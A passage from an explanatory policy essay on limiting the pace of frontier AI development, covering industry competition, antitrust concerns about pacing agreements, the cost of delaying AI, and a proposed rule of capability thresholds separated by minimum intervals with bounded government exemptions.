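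Competition within the United States creates a similar problem. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a common slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can hold back a model without a pace limit, but not that all companies will do so when a rival is about to overtake them. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its pause.

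An agreement between companies could remove the fear of being overtaken, but it might be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US competition law could treat it as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions protect companies only partly, so they would probably need the government's help. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

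Other critics distrust the people who would enforce a law. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, and feared that large companies would write rules that kept smaller ones out. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* expresses doubt that policymakers could design good safety standards for self-improving AI. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company keeps its new model away from research during the wait, but they could not decide how long the wait should be.

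If advanced AI can cure diseases, delaying it would also lead to deaths it could have prevented. In response to the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligent AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than it let die. If AI could prevent a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points.

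This rough calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay, and AI's other benefits, which would weaken it. It supports long delays only if companies and governments use the time well. Amodei makes the same point about the pause that some people proposed in 2023. He thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

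### Thresholds with a minimum interval

A combined rule could set a series of capability thresholds with a minimum interval between them. Developers would need adequate safeguards at each threshold, and outside institutions would have time to adapt even if the safeguards were ready early.

Suppose the thresholds are three doublings of METR's time horizon apart, which is the growth a rule could absorb in the AI Act example. An interval of 24 months between crossings would then allow one doubling every eight months, about half the present pace. If each rule can absorb the growth between two thresholds, the interval should be the time an institution needs to revise its rules. Evaluators would still have to detect when a model crossed a threshold, but they wouldn't need to measure how fast capability was growing.

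The interval would have to apply to training and internal use as well as to releases. Otherwise a company could pass several thresholds in private and release the models one at a time. Chips and research ideas would also accumulate during an interval, so the next model might pass two thresholds at once. In that case, the rule could require a full interval for each threshold passed.

Governments will want exemptions, such as in a war or if a foreign rival pulls ahead. As in the Dutch emissions corridors, even a short exemption can undo much of the limit. Suppose a rule allows AI capability to double every eight months, or nine times in six years, but lets a government suspend the limit for one of those years. If capability doubles every four months during the exempt year, the six-year total rises to 10.5 doublings. If self-improving AI brings a doubling every month that year, the total rises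 to 19.5.

The rule should therefore fix in advance how often governments can suspend it, for how long, and how fast capability may grow during a suspension. It could also lengthen the next interval to make up for the extra growth. The conditions for an exemption matter just as much. Anthropic's policy no longer requires a pause when the company lacks a significant lead, and Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law with the same exemption would seldom require any of them to pause.
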